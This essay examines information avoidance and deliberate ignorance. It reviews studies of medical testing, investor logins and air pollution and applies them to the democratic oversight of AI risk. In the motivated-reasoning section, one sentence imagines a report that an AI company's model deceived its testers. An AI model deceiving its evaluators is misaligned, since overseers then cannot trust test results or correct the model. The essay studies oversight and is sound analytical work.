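# Information avoidance and democratic oversight of AI

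## What is information avoidance, and why would anyone refuse free and useful information?

Information avoidance is the choice not to obtain, or not to attend to, information that a person knows is available, even when it is free. In 2007, James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, decided not to find out whether he carried a particular genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, according to the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance*. He had already had his genome sequenced, so the answer would have cost him almost nothing. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel began their essay *Homo Ignorans* (2016) with Watson's decision. They call this behaviour deliberate ignorance, the conscious choice not to seek or use information.

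Researchers have studied information avoidance mostly in private life, among patients, investors and shoppers, but it could matter in politics too. There is now a good deal of evidence about the harms that AI systems cause or might cause, including test results, incident reports, forecasts and expert assessments. Much of this AI risk information comes from frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and much of it is public and free. Some of it is frightening, and some would oblige its readers to act. A government can lose control of a technology if the people responsible for overseeing it avoid such information, even when nobody is hiding it.

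### What counts as avoidance

In *Information Avoidance*, a review of research in economics and psychology, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) set two conditions for information avoidance. The person must know that the information is available, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would turn it down even if access were free.

People can avoid information only if they know it exists, which rules out most ignorance. Someone who has never heard that AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities cannot be avoiding the results. Knowing that information exists doesn't require knowing what it contains. A lecturer may know that her students have filled in rating forms without knowing how they rated her. But people can also avoid information whose content they know quite precisely. Golman and colleagues count it as avoidance when someone who knows their bank account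 is empty chooses not to log in and look at the balance.

The condition about cost is harder to apply, since nearly all information takes some time to get. A patient who skips an expensive test may be saving money, avoiding the result, or both, and may use the price as an excuse even to herself. The clearest evidence of avoidance comes from people who pay not to know. In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, which the review describes, participants could learn whether they carried herpes. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the type 1 virus, and 16 percent did so for type 2, a sexually transmitted infection that most of them thought was more serious.

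Several things besides information avoidance leave people uninformed or wrong, and they can look the same from the outside. One is rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because learning takes more effort than it is worth. The economist Anthony Downs used the idea in 1957 to explain why voters know so little. One vote hardly ever changes a result, so voters gain little by studying the issues. A nurse who skips a two-hundred-page safety report on a new AI model because it would take up her weekend is rationally ignorant. She would read a one-minute summary, whereas someone avoiding the report's contents would turn that down too.

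Motivated reasoning begins after a person receives information, when they interpret it to fit what they want to believe. For example, a man with his savings in an AI company might read that the company's model deceived its testers, and decide within a minute that the test must have been unrealistic. He may be right, but his reasoning is motivated because he would never have questioned the same test if the model had passed.

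Strategic ignorance is staying uninformed to escape blame, liability or a duty to act. Suppose a manager at an AI company cancels a test of whether a model helps with weapons-making, because she would have to report a bad result to the regulator. She may feel no dread about the answer. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts sometimes treat such a person as having known. One way to detect strategic motives is to change who can see the choice. Poulsen and Roos ran a bargaining game in which one player could decide whether to look at the other's demand before making his own. Over 80 percent of players looked when they could do so in secret, but when the opponent could see whether they had looked, over 80 percent, after some practice, chose not to. A person who avoids information out of dread would refuse it in secret too.

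Real people mix these motives, and the 2017 review defines avoidance broadly, including both strategic ignorance and biased interpretation. The separate names are still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Shorter reports help the nurse, but not someone who is afraid of what the report contains, or the manager who prevented a report by cancelling the test.

### Forms and motives

The simplest form of avoidance is not obtaining the information. Eil and Rao had people take an IQ test or be rated on their looks by other participants, then gave each person a hint about their result. Those who got a disappointing hint were less likely to ask for the full result, and some paid not to see it.

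People can also obtain information and then pay no attention to it. In experiments from 1967, Brock and Balloun played recorded speeches obscured by static, which listeners could clear by pressing a button repeatedly. Smokers pressed more during a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than during one affirming it, and non-smokers did the reverse.

Biased interpretation comes later still. Babcock and colleagues gave negotiators the materials of a legal case, told them which side they would represent, and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's decision. Negotiators who learned their side before reading made far more biased predictions than those who learned it afterwards, and they more often ended in a costly deadlock. Both groups read the same file, so it mattered whether they knew their side while reading it.

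As a last resort, people can avoid information they have already received by forgetting it. Shu and Gino gave participants a chance to cheat on a paid task. Participants who cheated went on to remember fewer items than those who did not from a moral code they had read. The gap remained even when the researchers paid for accurate recall.

A legislator could use any of these on a briefing about AI. She could decline the invitation, which attendance records would show. They would not show whether she answered messages during the briefing, concluded that the witness had a grudge, or remembered only the part about economic growth by the next session.

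Hertwig and Engel sorted the motives for avoiding information by what ignorance does for the person who chooses it. It can regulate emotion and prevent regret, as it presumably did for Watson. It can preserve suspense, as when people ask friends not to tell them the score of a match they have recorded. It can also protect performance. Huck, Szech and Wenner told workers that half of them would earn €1 for each tedious task and half would earn €0.10, and 31.6 percent chose not to learn their own rate until they had finished. These workers did as well as people who knew they had the high rate, and better than people who knew they had the low one. Ignorance can be strategic, as when a union leader avoids polling the members so that management cannot be sure how tired of the strike the members are. It can keep judgement fair, as when an examiner marks scripts without names. Finally, it can keep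 the amount of information manageable, a motive that overlaps with rational ignorance.

Some people stay ignorant to escape their own conscience. Dana, Weber and Kuang offered players a choice between 6 units of money and 5. Depending on a hidden fact, taking the 6 left another person with either 1 unit or 5. Players could uncover the fact at no cost and in private, but only 56 percent did. More players took the 6 in this version than when the experimenters showed them the other person's payoff from the start. Grossman and van der Weele later found that more people will look after they have made their choice, when they can no longer feel obliged to give anything up. An official who suspects that reading a report would commit her to a long fight with an industry is in a similar position, even if nobody else would know she had read it.

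Avoiding information is often reasonable for the person doing it. Golman and colleagues argue that how a belief feels is a legitimate part of someone's welfare, and a person at risk of an untreatable disease may live happily for years without a test. But avoidance may also harm others. Someone who avoids an HIV test can infect a partner, and a voter who avoids news about a public danger leaves everyone else a little less protected.

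### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

Under standard decision theory, people should not refuse free and useful information. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that a person with coherent preferences never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Leonard Savage had independently proved the result in 1954, and Frank Ramsey had written a similar proof in a note that stayed unpublished until Brian Skyrms came across it in a Cambridge archive in 1986. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

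The idea behind the proof is that a person who looks at the information can still do whatever she would have done without it, so looking adds possible plans and removes none.

In a simple example, a danger is present with probability 0.3. A precaution costs 2 and protects completely, while facing the danger without it costs 10. The grid below shows each cost multiplied by its probability.

| | Danger (0.3) | No danger (0.7) | Total |
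|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Do nothing | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Without information, the person has to pick one row, and she takes the precaution at a cost of 2. If she can first find out whether the danger is real, she can pick the lower entry in each column, taking the precaution when there is danger and doing nothing when there is none. Her expected cost falls to 0.6, so the information is worth the difference, 1.4.

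Good's proof covers any number of acts and any number of possible observations. Write f(j, k) for the utility of act j weighted by the probability of observation k. The informed person gets the best entry in every column, and the uninformed person gets the best row:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever she observes. The information is then useless to her, but harmless.

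The theorem covers only a person acting alone. When other people react to what someone knows, ignorance can be an advantage, as it is for the union leader. Philosophers have also questioned the theorem for a person acting alone. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that it may be false, and that the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, which looking first does not always achieve. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible decision theories for such people. That limit is relevant to AI because few people could put a single number on the chance that an AI system will cause a disaster. Still, neither objection involves fear or would explain why someone pays $10 to avoid a test result.

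### When beliefs themselves hurt

Good's theorem also assumes that people care about what happens to them and not about what they believe in the meantime. Economists who drop this assumption speak of belief-based utility, the pleasure or distress of holding a belief, apart from any decision the belief helps with.

Suppose the person in the example feels dread equal to k times the square of the probability she gives to the danger, so that k is her dread when she is certain of it. While she stays ignorant, she believes the probability is 0.3, so her dread is 0.09k. If she finds out, she has a 0.3 chance of dread k and a 0.7 chance of none, so her expected dread rises by 0.21k to 0.3k. The information still saves her 1.4 in costs, so she avoids it only when 0.21k is greater than 1.4, which means k must exceed about 6.7. Since the harm itself costs 10, certain knowledge of it would have to feel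 about two thirds as bad as the harm. Some people must feel that way about some diagnoses, but the condition is demanding.

The threshold depends on how likely the danger was to begin with.

| Probability of danger | Value of the information | Added dread | Avoids when k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09k | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.16k | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.21k | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25k | 4.0 |
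| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09k | 2.2 |

If the probability of danger is above 0.2, she would take the precaution even without the information, so the information helps her only if it shows that the precaution is unnecessary. This happens less often as the danger becomes more likely, so the information is less useful to her and less dread is enough to make her avoid it.

Now suppose she is a citizen facing a public danger, and the precaution is a law. If her becoming informed has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding whether society makes the right decision, the practical value of the information to her drops from 1.4 to 0.0014. Her dread stays the same because she feels all of it herself. She now avoids the information whenever k exceeds about 0.0067, so even faint unease would be enough. This is the main theoretical reason to think that avoidance may be easier in politics than in private life.

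That calculation counts only her own losses. A citizen who gave full weight to the same loss falling on a thousand other people would again value the information at about 1.4, and her threshold would return to roughly 6.7. Each voter's influence shrinks as the electorate grows, but the number of people affected grows too, so a fully public-spirited voter has about as much reason to look as someone making a private decision. Most voters presumably fall between this voter and a purely self-interested one. The same division by a thousand also makes rational ignorance more likely. If reading a report takes effort worth 0.01, a self-interested citizen will skip it even if she feels no dread. We would therefore expect low public knowledge of AI risk with or without dread, so low knowledge alone is not enough evidence that people are avoiding information.

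Her avoidance depends on the assumption that dread rises faster than probability. If dread were instead k times the probability, it would be 0.3k before she found out and 0.3k on average afterwards, so no value of k would make her avoid finding out. If dread rose steeply at first and then more slowly, for instance as k times the square root of the probability, it would be about 0.55k before she found out and 0.3k on average afterwards. She would then want to find out even if she could do nothing with the answer.

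The evidence on which curve describes people is mixed. In their 2017 review, Golman and colleagues note that if good feeling is a concave function of belief (the mirror image of dread that rises faster than probability), people should avoid nearly all information that has no practical use. They do not. Participants in an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter paid to learn facts that could not change the best decision. The reviewers also hold that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. They cite a study of bowel surgery patients by Smith and colleagues, in which patients whose operation was permanent grew happier over six months, until they were as content as the general population, while those who might one day have theirs reversed grew steadily less happy. But people decide whether to look based on how much they fear a result, which can differ from how distressed they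 are after learning it.

The example also assumes that the person stays frightened of the danger even after she is protected. When protection brings relief, avoidance should fade, and survey evidence suggests that it does. When Yaniv, Benador and Sagi asked people about hypothetical medical tests, between 33 and 47 percent were willing to take one if no treatment existed, compared with between 80 and 93 percent if one did. People's willingness to learn about AI risk may likewise depend in large part on whether they think anyone has a remedy.

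### Models built on attention

*The ostrich effect* (Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi, 2009) offers a different mechanism. The ostrich effect is people's tendency to check information less often when they expect bad news, and the paper's model explains it by how attention affects feelings. In the model, an investor hears from the news how the market has done. She can check her own portfolio now or wait, and she will learn its value later either way.

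Checking has two main effects on an investor. Definite knowledge affects her more strongly than suspicion, by a proportion α. Checking also lets her get used to the new situation at once. If she looks away, she adjusts only partly, and a fraction θ of the market news can still disappoint her later. If she is neutral about risk and the market news is p, her emotional gain from checking is (α − θ) × p.

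Suppose α is 0.5, θ is 0.2 and the market loss is 10. If she checks, she feels a loss of 15 today and nothing afterwards. If she looks away, she feels a loss of 10 today and, because she has adjusted to a loss of only 8, another 2 when the statement arrives. That makes 12 in all, 3 less than if she had checked. After a market gain of 10, checking gives her 3 more units of pleasure than looking away. When θ is larger than α, she would do better to face bad news promptly and put off good news.

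A third effect comes from risk aversion. When the market is flat, an investor who is even slightly risk-averse does better to wait, because paying attention magnifies her possible disappointment more than her possible pleasure. But information can also help her decide whether to trade, and in Karlsson and colleagues' model she looks whenever that benefit outweighs the expected displeasure of looking. They therefore predict that investors check less after bad news but don't stop checking, and records of investors' logins support this prediction.

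The model can explain avoidance without a special curve for dread, because the boost from attention can be enough by itself. But it assumes that the news arrives eventually. A pension statement comes whether or not anyone wants it, while a citizen has no fixed date for learning how dangerous a technology was. If she could put off the news forever, the later disappointment of 2 would drop out of the sum, and looking away would spare her 5 units instead of 3.

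The information-gap account takes attention further. Golman and Loewenstein (2018), in *Information Gaps*, define an information gap as a specific question that a person recognises and is aware of, and they let utility depend on beliefs and on how much attention each belief receives, as well as on material payoffs. Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, then break the desire for an answer into a sum:

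desire for information = instrumental value + curiosity + motivated attention

Instrumental value is how much the answer helps with later decisions. Curiosity is the gain from reducing uncertainty while attention stays fixed, and in the model it is never negative. Motivated attention is the change in feeling that comes from thinking about the matter more after learning the answer. It is positive when the expected answer is pleasant to think about and negative when it is unpleasant.

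A translator might come across a forecast of how soon AI will replace people in her trade. Reading it would help her decide whether to retrain, and she is curious about the answer. But she expects bad news, and she knows that after reading it she would think about little else for a week. She will leave it unread if avoiding that week of brooding matters more to her than satisfying her curiosity and making a better decision combined.

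Dividing the desire in this way answers an objection that Eliaz and Spiegler raised against earlier theories. Many of those theories imply that a person who avoids information when she expects bad news must also avoid it when she expects good news. The squared dread in the worked example has the same flaw. It adds 0.09k whether the probability of danger is 0.1 or 0.9, so avoidance varied with the odds only because the usefulness of the information did. If the theory includes attention, a person can consistently savour good news and shun bad news.

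In five online experiments with 2,361 participants, Golman and colleagues tested parts of the account. Some participants tried to solve picture puzzles for a $2 bonus. The last puzzle was so hard that only a fifth of people had solved it in a trial run. Participants could then click to see its solution, and the researchers required repeated clicks to measure how much effort they would make. People were keener to learn the answer when that one puzzle had probably cost them the bonus, and keener right afterwards than a day later. In another experiment, participants took an easy or a hard test, and those who could expect a good score were more eager to see it. The researchers deliberately used useless information, and being less eager to see a test score is a milder reaction than refusing a warning. But the results do show that what people expect to learn affects how much they want to know.

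On this account, making a question more salient, so that it comes to mind more readily, increases curiosity and should draw people towards the answer. If the question is unpleasant, this holds only when earlier attention does not increase the shock of finding out. When it does, a campaign that keeps AI risk constantly in view could lead some people to avoid the details. Someone who has never asked herself whether AI is dangerous has no information gap, so she feels neither curiosity nor aversion, and she fails the awareness condition for the same reason.

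### Where avoidance could enter democratic oversight

Democratic oversight is the process by which the public and its representatives notice a problem, demand scrutiny, set rules and check that companies and agencies follow them. Different people carry out each step, and they have access to different information.

| Link | Who acts | What they could avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Citizens, journalists | Reports of AI incidents, forecasts of job losses or catastrophe |
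| Demand scrutiny | Voters, campaign groups, legislators | Expert briefings, hearings, letters from worried constituents |
| Set rules | Legislators, officials | Risk assessments, and replies to a public comment process, in which a government publishes a question or draft rule and invites anyone to respond in writing |
| Check | Regulators, auditors, company managers | Test results, the tests that would produce them, signs that a rule is not working |

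The worked example suggests that motives shift along this chain. A citizen with a thousandth of the influence avoids information once k passes 0.0067. A committee chair with a one-in-ten chance of deciding the outcome would need a k of about 0.67, and an executive who alone decides whether to release a product would need 6.7. The figures are invented, but the ordering follows from the logic. Dread should matter most among people with little power, because they give up little by avoiding information. Fear of blame should matter more as power grows, because nobody holds a voter responsible for failing to read a safety report, while the executive may face a lawsuit or a duty to act on what she learns. Strategic ignorance is therefore more plausible among those with the most power, and a disclosure regime (the rules that say what AI companies must report, to whom and with what consequences) can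 itself make knowledge risky for them to have.

Organisations can avoid information in ways that individuals cannot. The 2017 review by Golman and colleagues cites Heimer's suggestion that organisations may deliberately divide up tasks so that no single person sees the whole. It also cites Rayner's account of a programme to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay, on the American east coast. The programme relied on an elaborate computer model in which the water kept getting cleaner, but samples from the bay showed no discernible change. Little attention or money went to the field measurements that could have confirmed the failure, and the simulated improvement became the benchmark of success. An AI regulator could go wrong in much the same way if it checked whether companies had filed their safety plans but never whether their models behaved as the plans described, even if every official read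 everything she received.

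## What do studies of health, money and climate show?

### Health

Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, never take the blood test that shows whether they will develop it. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of carrying the mutation, which inevitably leads to the disease. In *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) counted 9,407 tests at 23 British centres between 1993 and 2014. They estimated that 17.4 percent of people at 50 percent risk had taken one. Of those who had, 54.8 percent learned that they did not carry the mutation.

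A test result for Huntington's disease can help people plan, even though no approved treatment slows the disease. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) report that people who knew they had the disease made different decisions about matters such as retirement. The test is also inexpensive and perfectly predictive, which gives further reason to doubt that people decline it because the result is useless. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made these decisions as if they did not have the disease, whereas someone who was merely unsure, and who faced an even chance of an early death, would presumably hedge.

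Oster and colleagues also found that people at higher risk were more likely to take the test. This counts against the simple model of dread in the previous section, in which avoidance becomes easier as the danger becomes more likely. Their explanation is that an untested person can choose to believe she is healthy, and enjoys that belief but plans badly because of it. The more likely she is to be ill, the more harm she can expect from planning badly, so at some point she does better to find out.

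Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, offer a rival explanation for the optimism. Huntington's damages brain circuits that people need in order to notice their own deficits. In studies they review, patients overrated their own abilities but judged other people's accurately. Another study followed people who already knew they carried the mutation, and half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. They can't have been avoiding the genetic result, because they already had it. Impaired awareness would also explain why some participants in Oster and colleagues' data put their risk at zero when an examiner's observations implied 99 percent or more, and why this was most common among people with the clearest symptoms.

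Brain damage cannot explain why people without the Huntington's mutation avoid the test, and they make up about half of those at risk. The possibility of brain damage therefore weakens the evidence that people deceive themselves about symptoms much more than the evidence that they refuse the test. It also means that the most extreme optimism in the Huntington's data may not occur in healthy people thinking about other dangers.

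In *1993–2014*, a review of two decades of testing at the University of Genoa, 120 applicants filled in a questionnaire about their motives. The main reason for taking the test was the need to know, which 65 percent gave, and the main reason against was the difficulty of accepting a positive result. Fifty of the 120 did not complete the process, although only two people blamed its complexity. They had all gone to a clinic and asked about the test, so they were probably more willing to know than most people.

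Uptake can be much higher when patients can act on the result. In Norway, doctors offered a genetic test to 128 people from families with a hereditary form of melanoma, a skin cancer that regular checks can catch early, and 126 accepted, according to *Uptake of genetic counseling, genetic testing and surveillance in hereditary malignant melanoma*. This 98 percent isn't comparable with the British figure of 17.4 percent, because the Norwegian relatives had contacted the clinic themselves, while the British estimate covers everyone at risk. The Genoa applicants, 58 percent of whom completed the process, are a fairer comparison. The gap is still wide, though melanoma is also less certain to develop than Huntington's and less terrible to live with.

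Researchers may soon have a better way to study whether the availability of treatment affects people's decisions to get tested. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide by May 2027 whether to approve AMT-130, a gene therapy that could become the first treatment to slow Huntington's disease, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. If the agency approves it, researchers will be able to compare uptake of the Huntington's test before and after people could act on the result.

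The aversion appears weaker in more ordinary screening. In *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, Rebecca Thornton (2008) reported an experiment in rural Malawi in which people took an HIV test and then had to travel to a centre to get the result. Only 34 percent of those offered no reward went. Thornton had randomly assigned cash rewards for collecting the result, and even the smallest doubled that share. A small payment is unlikely to sway someone terrified of the answer, so many of those who stayed away must have felt only mild reluctance or found the trip a nuisance. A researcher who saw only the 34 percent could easily have mistaken this for widespread dread.

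### Money

Financial companies record every login, so researchers can measure how often people check their accounts without having to ask them. Karlsson and colleagues used Swedish and American login records to test for the ostrich effect. When the recent market average was 1 percent higher, logins were 5 to 6 percent higher in the American data but only about 1 percent higher in the Swedish data.

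*Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) used daily records from 2007 and 2008 for about 1.2 million Americans with retirement accounts at Vanguard, a large investment company. It focused on 100,000 who received no statements by post and so had to log in to see their balance. Logins fell by 9.5 percent on the day after a drop in the Dow Jones index of American shares, and by about 4 percent when a standard measure of expected market turbulence rose by ten points, for example from 20 to 30.

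The idea that people log in less after a market fall because they have less reason to trade cannot explain several of Sicherman and colleagues' findings. The median investor logged in on 36 days in two years and traded on one, so most visits had little to do with trading. Investors were also more likely to check their accounts on both Saturday and Sunday when the market had done well in the preceding week, although prices do not change at weekends. People who held only bonds logged in more when shares were down, presumably because they enjoyed seeing that they had escaped the losses.

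The 9.5 percent is an average over people who behaved very differently. In an earlier draft, the same researchers found a statistically significant link between market returns and logins in about 14 percent of individual accounts. Of these investors, 79 percent logged in less after the market fell and 21 percent logged in more. Many of the other accounts had too few logins to show a pattern.

Market falls affected how often investors checked their accounts more than how they traded. After a fall, fewer people logged in, but a larger share of them traded, and the total number of traders hardly changed. The missing visits were probably largely by people who would have looked without trading. Investors with a clear ostrich pattern did trade less in falling markets, but this may have helped them, since small investors tend to sell after a fall and miss the recovery. A drop in attention is therefore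 weak evidence that people made worse decisions.

In *The Meerkat Effect*, Gherzi, Egan and colleagues (2014) set out to link the ostrich effect to personality, using data on 617 clients of Barclays Wealth Management in Britain from 2004 to 2009. Contrary to the ostrich effect, these investors logged in more on days when the market fell, as well as on days when it rose. Gherzi and colleagues compared them to meerkats, which jump up and growl when danger appears. The pattern held when the researchers left out logins that led to a trade, and at weekends after a large move on the Friday. Investors who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to be anxious, increased their checking more steeply after losses than calmer investors did, apparently out of fear.

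The two studies' findings are more similar than their names suggest. Sicherman and colleagues also fitted a model in which logins could depend on both the size and direction of a market move. The table gives approximate changes in daily logins from that model and from Gherzi and colleagues' main model.

| Market move | Sicherman and colleagues | Gherzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall, however small | −6% | Not estimated |
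| Each percentage point of gain | +2.5% | +6% |
| Each percentage point of loss | +2% | +2% |

In both samples, a larger fall brought more logins than a smaller one. But in the American sample, logins also dropped by about 6 percent as soon as the market went from flat to falling. They were about 4 percent below normal after a 1 percent fall and back to normal after a fall of roughly 3 percent. After larger falls, investors logged in more than on a flat day, but such falls were rare and came mostly in the financial crisis of late 2008. Gherzi and colleagues could not detect a sudden drop at zero because their model had no term for one. A large drop would probably have weakened the rise they found after losses, though, so it seems likely that their investors were less inclined to avoid looking after losses than those in the American sample.

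The investors Gherzi and colleagues studied may not have been typical. They logged in on 37 percent of trading days and had to trade more than once a year to be included, so many of them could act on bad news at once. Only 617 of the 19,251 clients the bank invited completed the survey, and 93 percent of those were men. Gherzi and colleagues also matched logins to the market's movement on the same day, when a trader may want to react, while Sicherman and colleagues matched them to the day before. Over longer periods the results were mixed. When the market had fallen over five days, logins without a trade went down a little, as the ostrich effect predicts, but losses over twenty days made no clear difference.

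I expect people to avoid moderately bad news that they can't use, and to pay close attention to news that is very bad or calls for action. Both data sets are consistent with this, although neither research team designed its study to test it.

Bank account records extend the evidence to people who own no shares. In *The Ostrich in Us*, Olafsson and Pagel (2017) combined login records with data on income, spending and balances. They found that people look more when they have cash, less when they are in debt, and more again when a balance goes from negative to positive. People also log in when their income arrives, but that might only mean that they pay their bills on payday. Still, someone with an overdraft has more reason than most to watch the account. Whether people are avoiding their accounts or just not paying attention, Olafsson and Pagel's work with users of a financial app in Iceland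 indicates that they could avoid substantial penalty charges by checking more often.

In all these studies, people may be avoiding information they don't have or information they already know. Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Utility*, tried to separate these possibilities. They used 2012 to 2016 records from Barclays Stockbroking, a British trading platform, for about 69,000 accounts in the days after an investor had bought a stock. Investors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to log in if the stock had risen since the previous day than if it had not. After adjusting for the wider market, the rest of the investor's portfolio and other differences between investors, the gap was 1.5 points, or about 3 percent of the usual login rate. The researchers argue that investors must already have known how the stock was doing, since otherwise they would have logged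 in equally often after gains and losses. An investor might, for example, have seen the price elsewhere and logged in to enjoy the gain.

In a follow-up experiment, they asked investors to name their most valuable stock, told them how it had performed over six months, and then offered to pay them to answer a second set of questions about it. Investors whose stock had gained were 20.8 percent more likely to take part than those whose stock had lost. In another experiment, doubling the payment affected participation less than whether the stock was up or down. A third experiment offered some participants new information about the stock in the second survey, which barely changed how many took part. Investors whose stock had lost already knew the bad news, so those who declined were avoiding having to think about it.

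It isn't clear how much of this is avoidance. The login data compare winners with losers, so the difference could come from people savouring good news as much as from people shunning bad news. Pride may matter too. As Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues point out, investors chose these stocks, so a gain reflects well on them. Most people did not choose to develop AI, so they have less pride at stake in news of its failures than investors have in their stocks, or than engineers and executives have in models they worked on.

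### Air pollution and climate

Air pollution resembles AI risk more closely than a bank balance does, because it is a shared danger that no individual can remove. Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Ignorance and Perceived Control*, ran an experiment on it with 2,031 people in India. Everyone first read about the sources of air pollution, the illnesses it causes and how exposure translates into lost years of life. Only the treatment group also saw a list of simple ways to protect oneself, such as masks, air purifiers and proper ventilation. The researchers then asked participants whether they wanted to know the average loss of life expectancy in their own region.

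Each participant had only a 60 percent chance of getting their wish, so some saw the figure after saying they would rather not. After an unrelated task, those who had seen it had to recall it. This let the researchers measure refusal and forgetting in the same experiment.

In the group without the list of protective measures, 8 percent declined the information, and about 27 percent of those who saw the figure could not recall it a short time later. The list made people feel more in control and reduced the share who could not recall the figure to 20 percent, but it did not change the share who declined.

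The preregistered plan, *Perceived Control and Motivated Cognition about Air Pollution* (2022), predicted that the list would reduce refusals and improve recall, but only the recall prediction held overall. Only 8 percent declined, so the list could not have reduced refusals by much. Balietti and colleagues then divided participants by how clean they had believed their local air to be. Among the optimists, the list both reduced refusals and improved recall. This fits their theory, but they present it as an additional exploration, so it is weaker evidence than the overall results.

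Their theory explains why optimists should be the ones to avoid the figure. A person has a belief π about how bad the harm is, and she feels the effect of that belief until the harm arrives. She can reduce the harm by taking precautions, which cost more the further she takes them. She looks only if π is above this threshold:

(E[Z] − cE[Z²]) / (1 − cE[Z])

Z is the true harm, E[Z] its average, and E[Z²] the average of its square. The number c is larger when she believes more strongly that precautions work, and smaller when they are expensive.

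Suppose the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 8, so that its average is 5 and the average of its square is 34. If she thinks precautions are useless, c is 0 and the threshold is 5. Anyone who expects less than the average harm will avoid the truth, because it is, on average, worse than she expects. If she thinks precautions work well enough for c to be 0.05, the threshold falls to 4.4. A woman who expects a harm of 4.6 will now look, because knowing the true level lets her take the right amount of care, but a woman who expects a harm of 2 still won't. Anyone who expects the average harm or worse will look in either case, because the truth is, on average, no worse than she expects.

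The investor data and Balietti and colleagues' model suggest that different people avoid information. Investors looked less when they had reason to expect bad news. In the model, people look away when they have a comfortable belief to protect, as the untested people in the Huntington's study did. Both could be true, because a person who has just heard bad news may still hope that her own position is better than the headlines imply. The difference will matter when we ask who might be avoiding news about AI.

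Participants may have recalled the figure poorly because it was unpleasant and they put it out of their minds, or because it seemed useless and they paid little attention to it. Balietti and colleagues do not claim to know which. People who had asked not to see the figure but saw it anyway remembered it less well, which supports the first explanation, but they may simply have been less interested in the subject. The list might have helped people remember by making the figure less painful or more useful.

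The team repeated the experiment with 2,272 people in the United States, where the air is cleaner. The list again made participants feel more in control but had no overall effect on refusal or recall, although recall did improve among the optimists. Balietti, Budjan and colleagues (2026) have since published the work in *The Economic Journal* as *Strategic Ignorance and the Perceived Efficacy of Taking Action*. They call the key belief, that one's actions can influence an outcome, perceived efficacy.

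Balietti and colleagues mention climate change as an issue that people notoriously ignore, perhaps because they feel unable to control it, but their study did not test this. Their results should apply only partly to climate change. A mask protects its wearer whatever the neighbours do, while a household that cuts its own emissions gets almost none of the benefit. A list of things to do about climate change would therefore have to persuade people that others will act too. The American result is another reason for caution, because the list had less effect where the danger was milder, and many people think of climate change as a danger to others.

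### Is avoidance a trait?

*Measuring Information Preferences* (Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2021) uses a questionnaire to test whether some people avoid unpleasant information of every kind. If they did, we could predict who would avoid information about AI risk from how they treat their bank statements. The questionnaire describes situations in which a person could learn something useful but possibly painful, and asks whether she would want to know. In one, a doctor can estimate how long she is likely to live. The questions cover health, personal finance and personal characteristics, such as how others see her.

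In three studies with more than 2,300 people, the scores predicted whether participants would choose to receive real information in each of these areas and in others that the questionnaire did not cover. People's answers were fairly stable over time, but the same person could want to know everything about her finances and nothing about her health. There seems to be a general tendency to avoid information, with a good deal of variation by subject.

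Sicherman and colleagues found similar consistency among investors. People who checked their accounts less after market falls in the calm market of 2007 tended to do so again in the crash of 2008. But the study covers only financial information, so it doesn't tell us whether these investors also avoided seeing their doctors.

Rates of avoidance vary widely between studies. Only 8 percent of the Indian control group declined the pollution figure, but 58 percent of participants in *Strategic self-ignorance* (2016) ignored free information about the calories in a meal, and more than four in five British people at risk of Huntington's had not taken the test. These rates measure different things. Getting a genetic test involves appointments and counselling, which take far more effort than answering a question on a screen, and people who ignore a calorie count may want to enjoy their meal rather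 than avoid something they fear. Still, none of these rates could have been guessed from the others, so researchers who want to know how many people avoid information about AI will have to study that directly.

### What should carry over to AI

AI risk is shared, uncertain and technical, and none of the cases above is all three. The table compares them.

| Subject | Personal stakes | What a person can do | Clarity of the bad news |
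|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's disease | Her own life | Plan ahead, but not yet slow the disease | A yes or a no |
| Investments and bank accounts | Her own money | Trade, save or spend less | An exact sum |
| Air pollution | Her own health, and her neighbours' | Wear a mask, clean the air at home | An average for her region |
| AI risk | Her job, perhaps; otherwise shared with everyone | Retrain, vote, complain | Disputed forecasts and test results |

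Avoidance seems to grow with personal stakes. Sicherman and colleagues found that the ostrich effect was stronger in investors with larger balances and in older investors, who were closer to needing the money. If people respond similarly to information about AI, they should be more inclined to avoid a forecast about their own occupation than a report about a danger to humanity in general.

Weaker dread does not necessarily mean less avoidance, because by the previous section's calculation, even faint unease may be enough to deter a citizen who has little to gain from looking. The studies here cannot confirm this, because in each of them the person who looked could use the answer herself, by planning her retirement, selling a share or buying a mask. None of them measured how people treat information that is useful only if thousands of others also act on it, which is the kind a citizen reading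 about AI risk usually encounters.

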